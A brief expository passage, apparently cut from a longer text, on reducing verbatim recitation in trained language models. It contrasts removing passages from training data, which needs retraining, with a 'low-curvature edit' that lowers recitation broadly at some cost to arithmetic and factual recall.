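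After training, removing a passage from the data has no effect unless the developer retrains the model. A developer who only wants to reduce recitation overall could use the low-curvature edit, which doesn't require a list of flagged passages but weakens arithmetic and factual recall.
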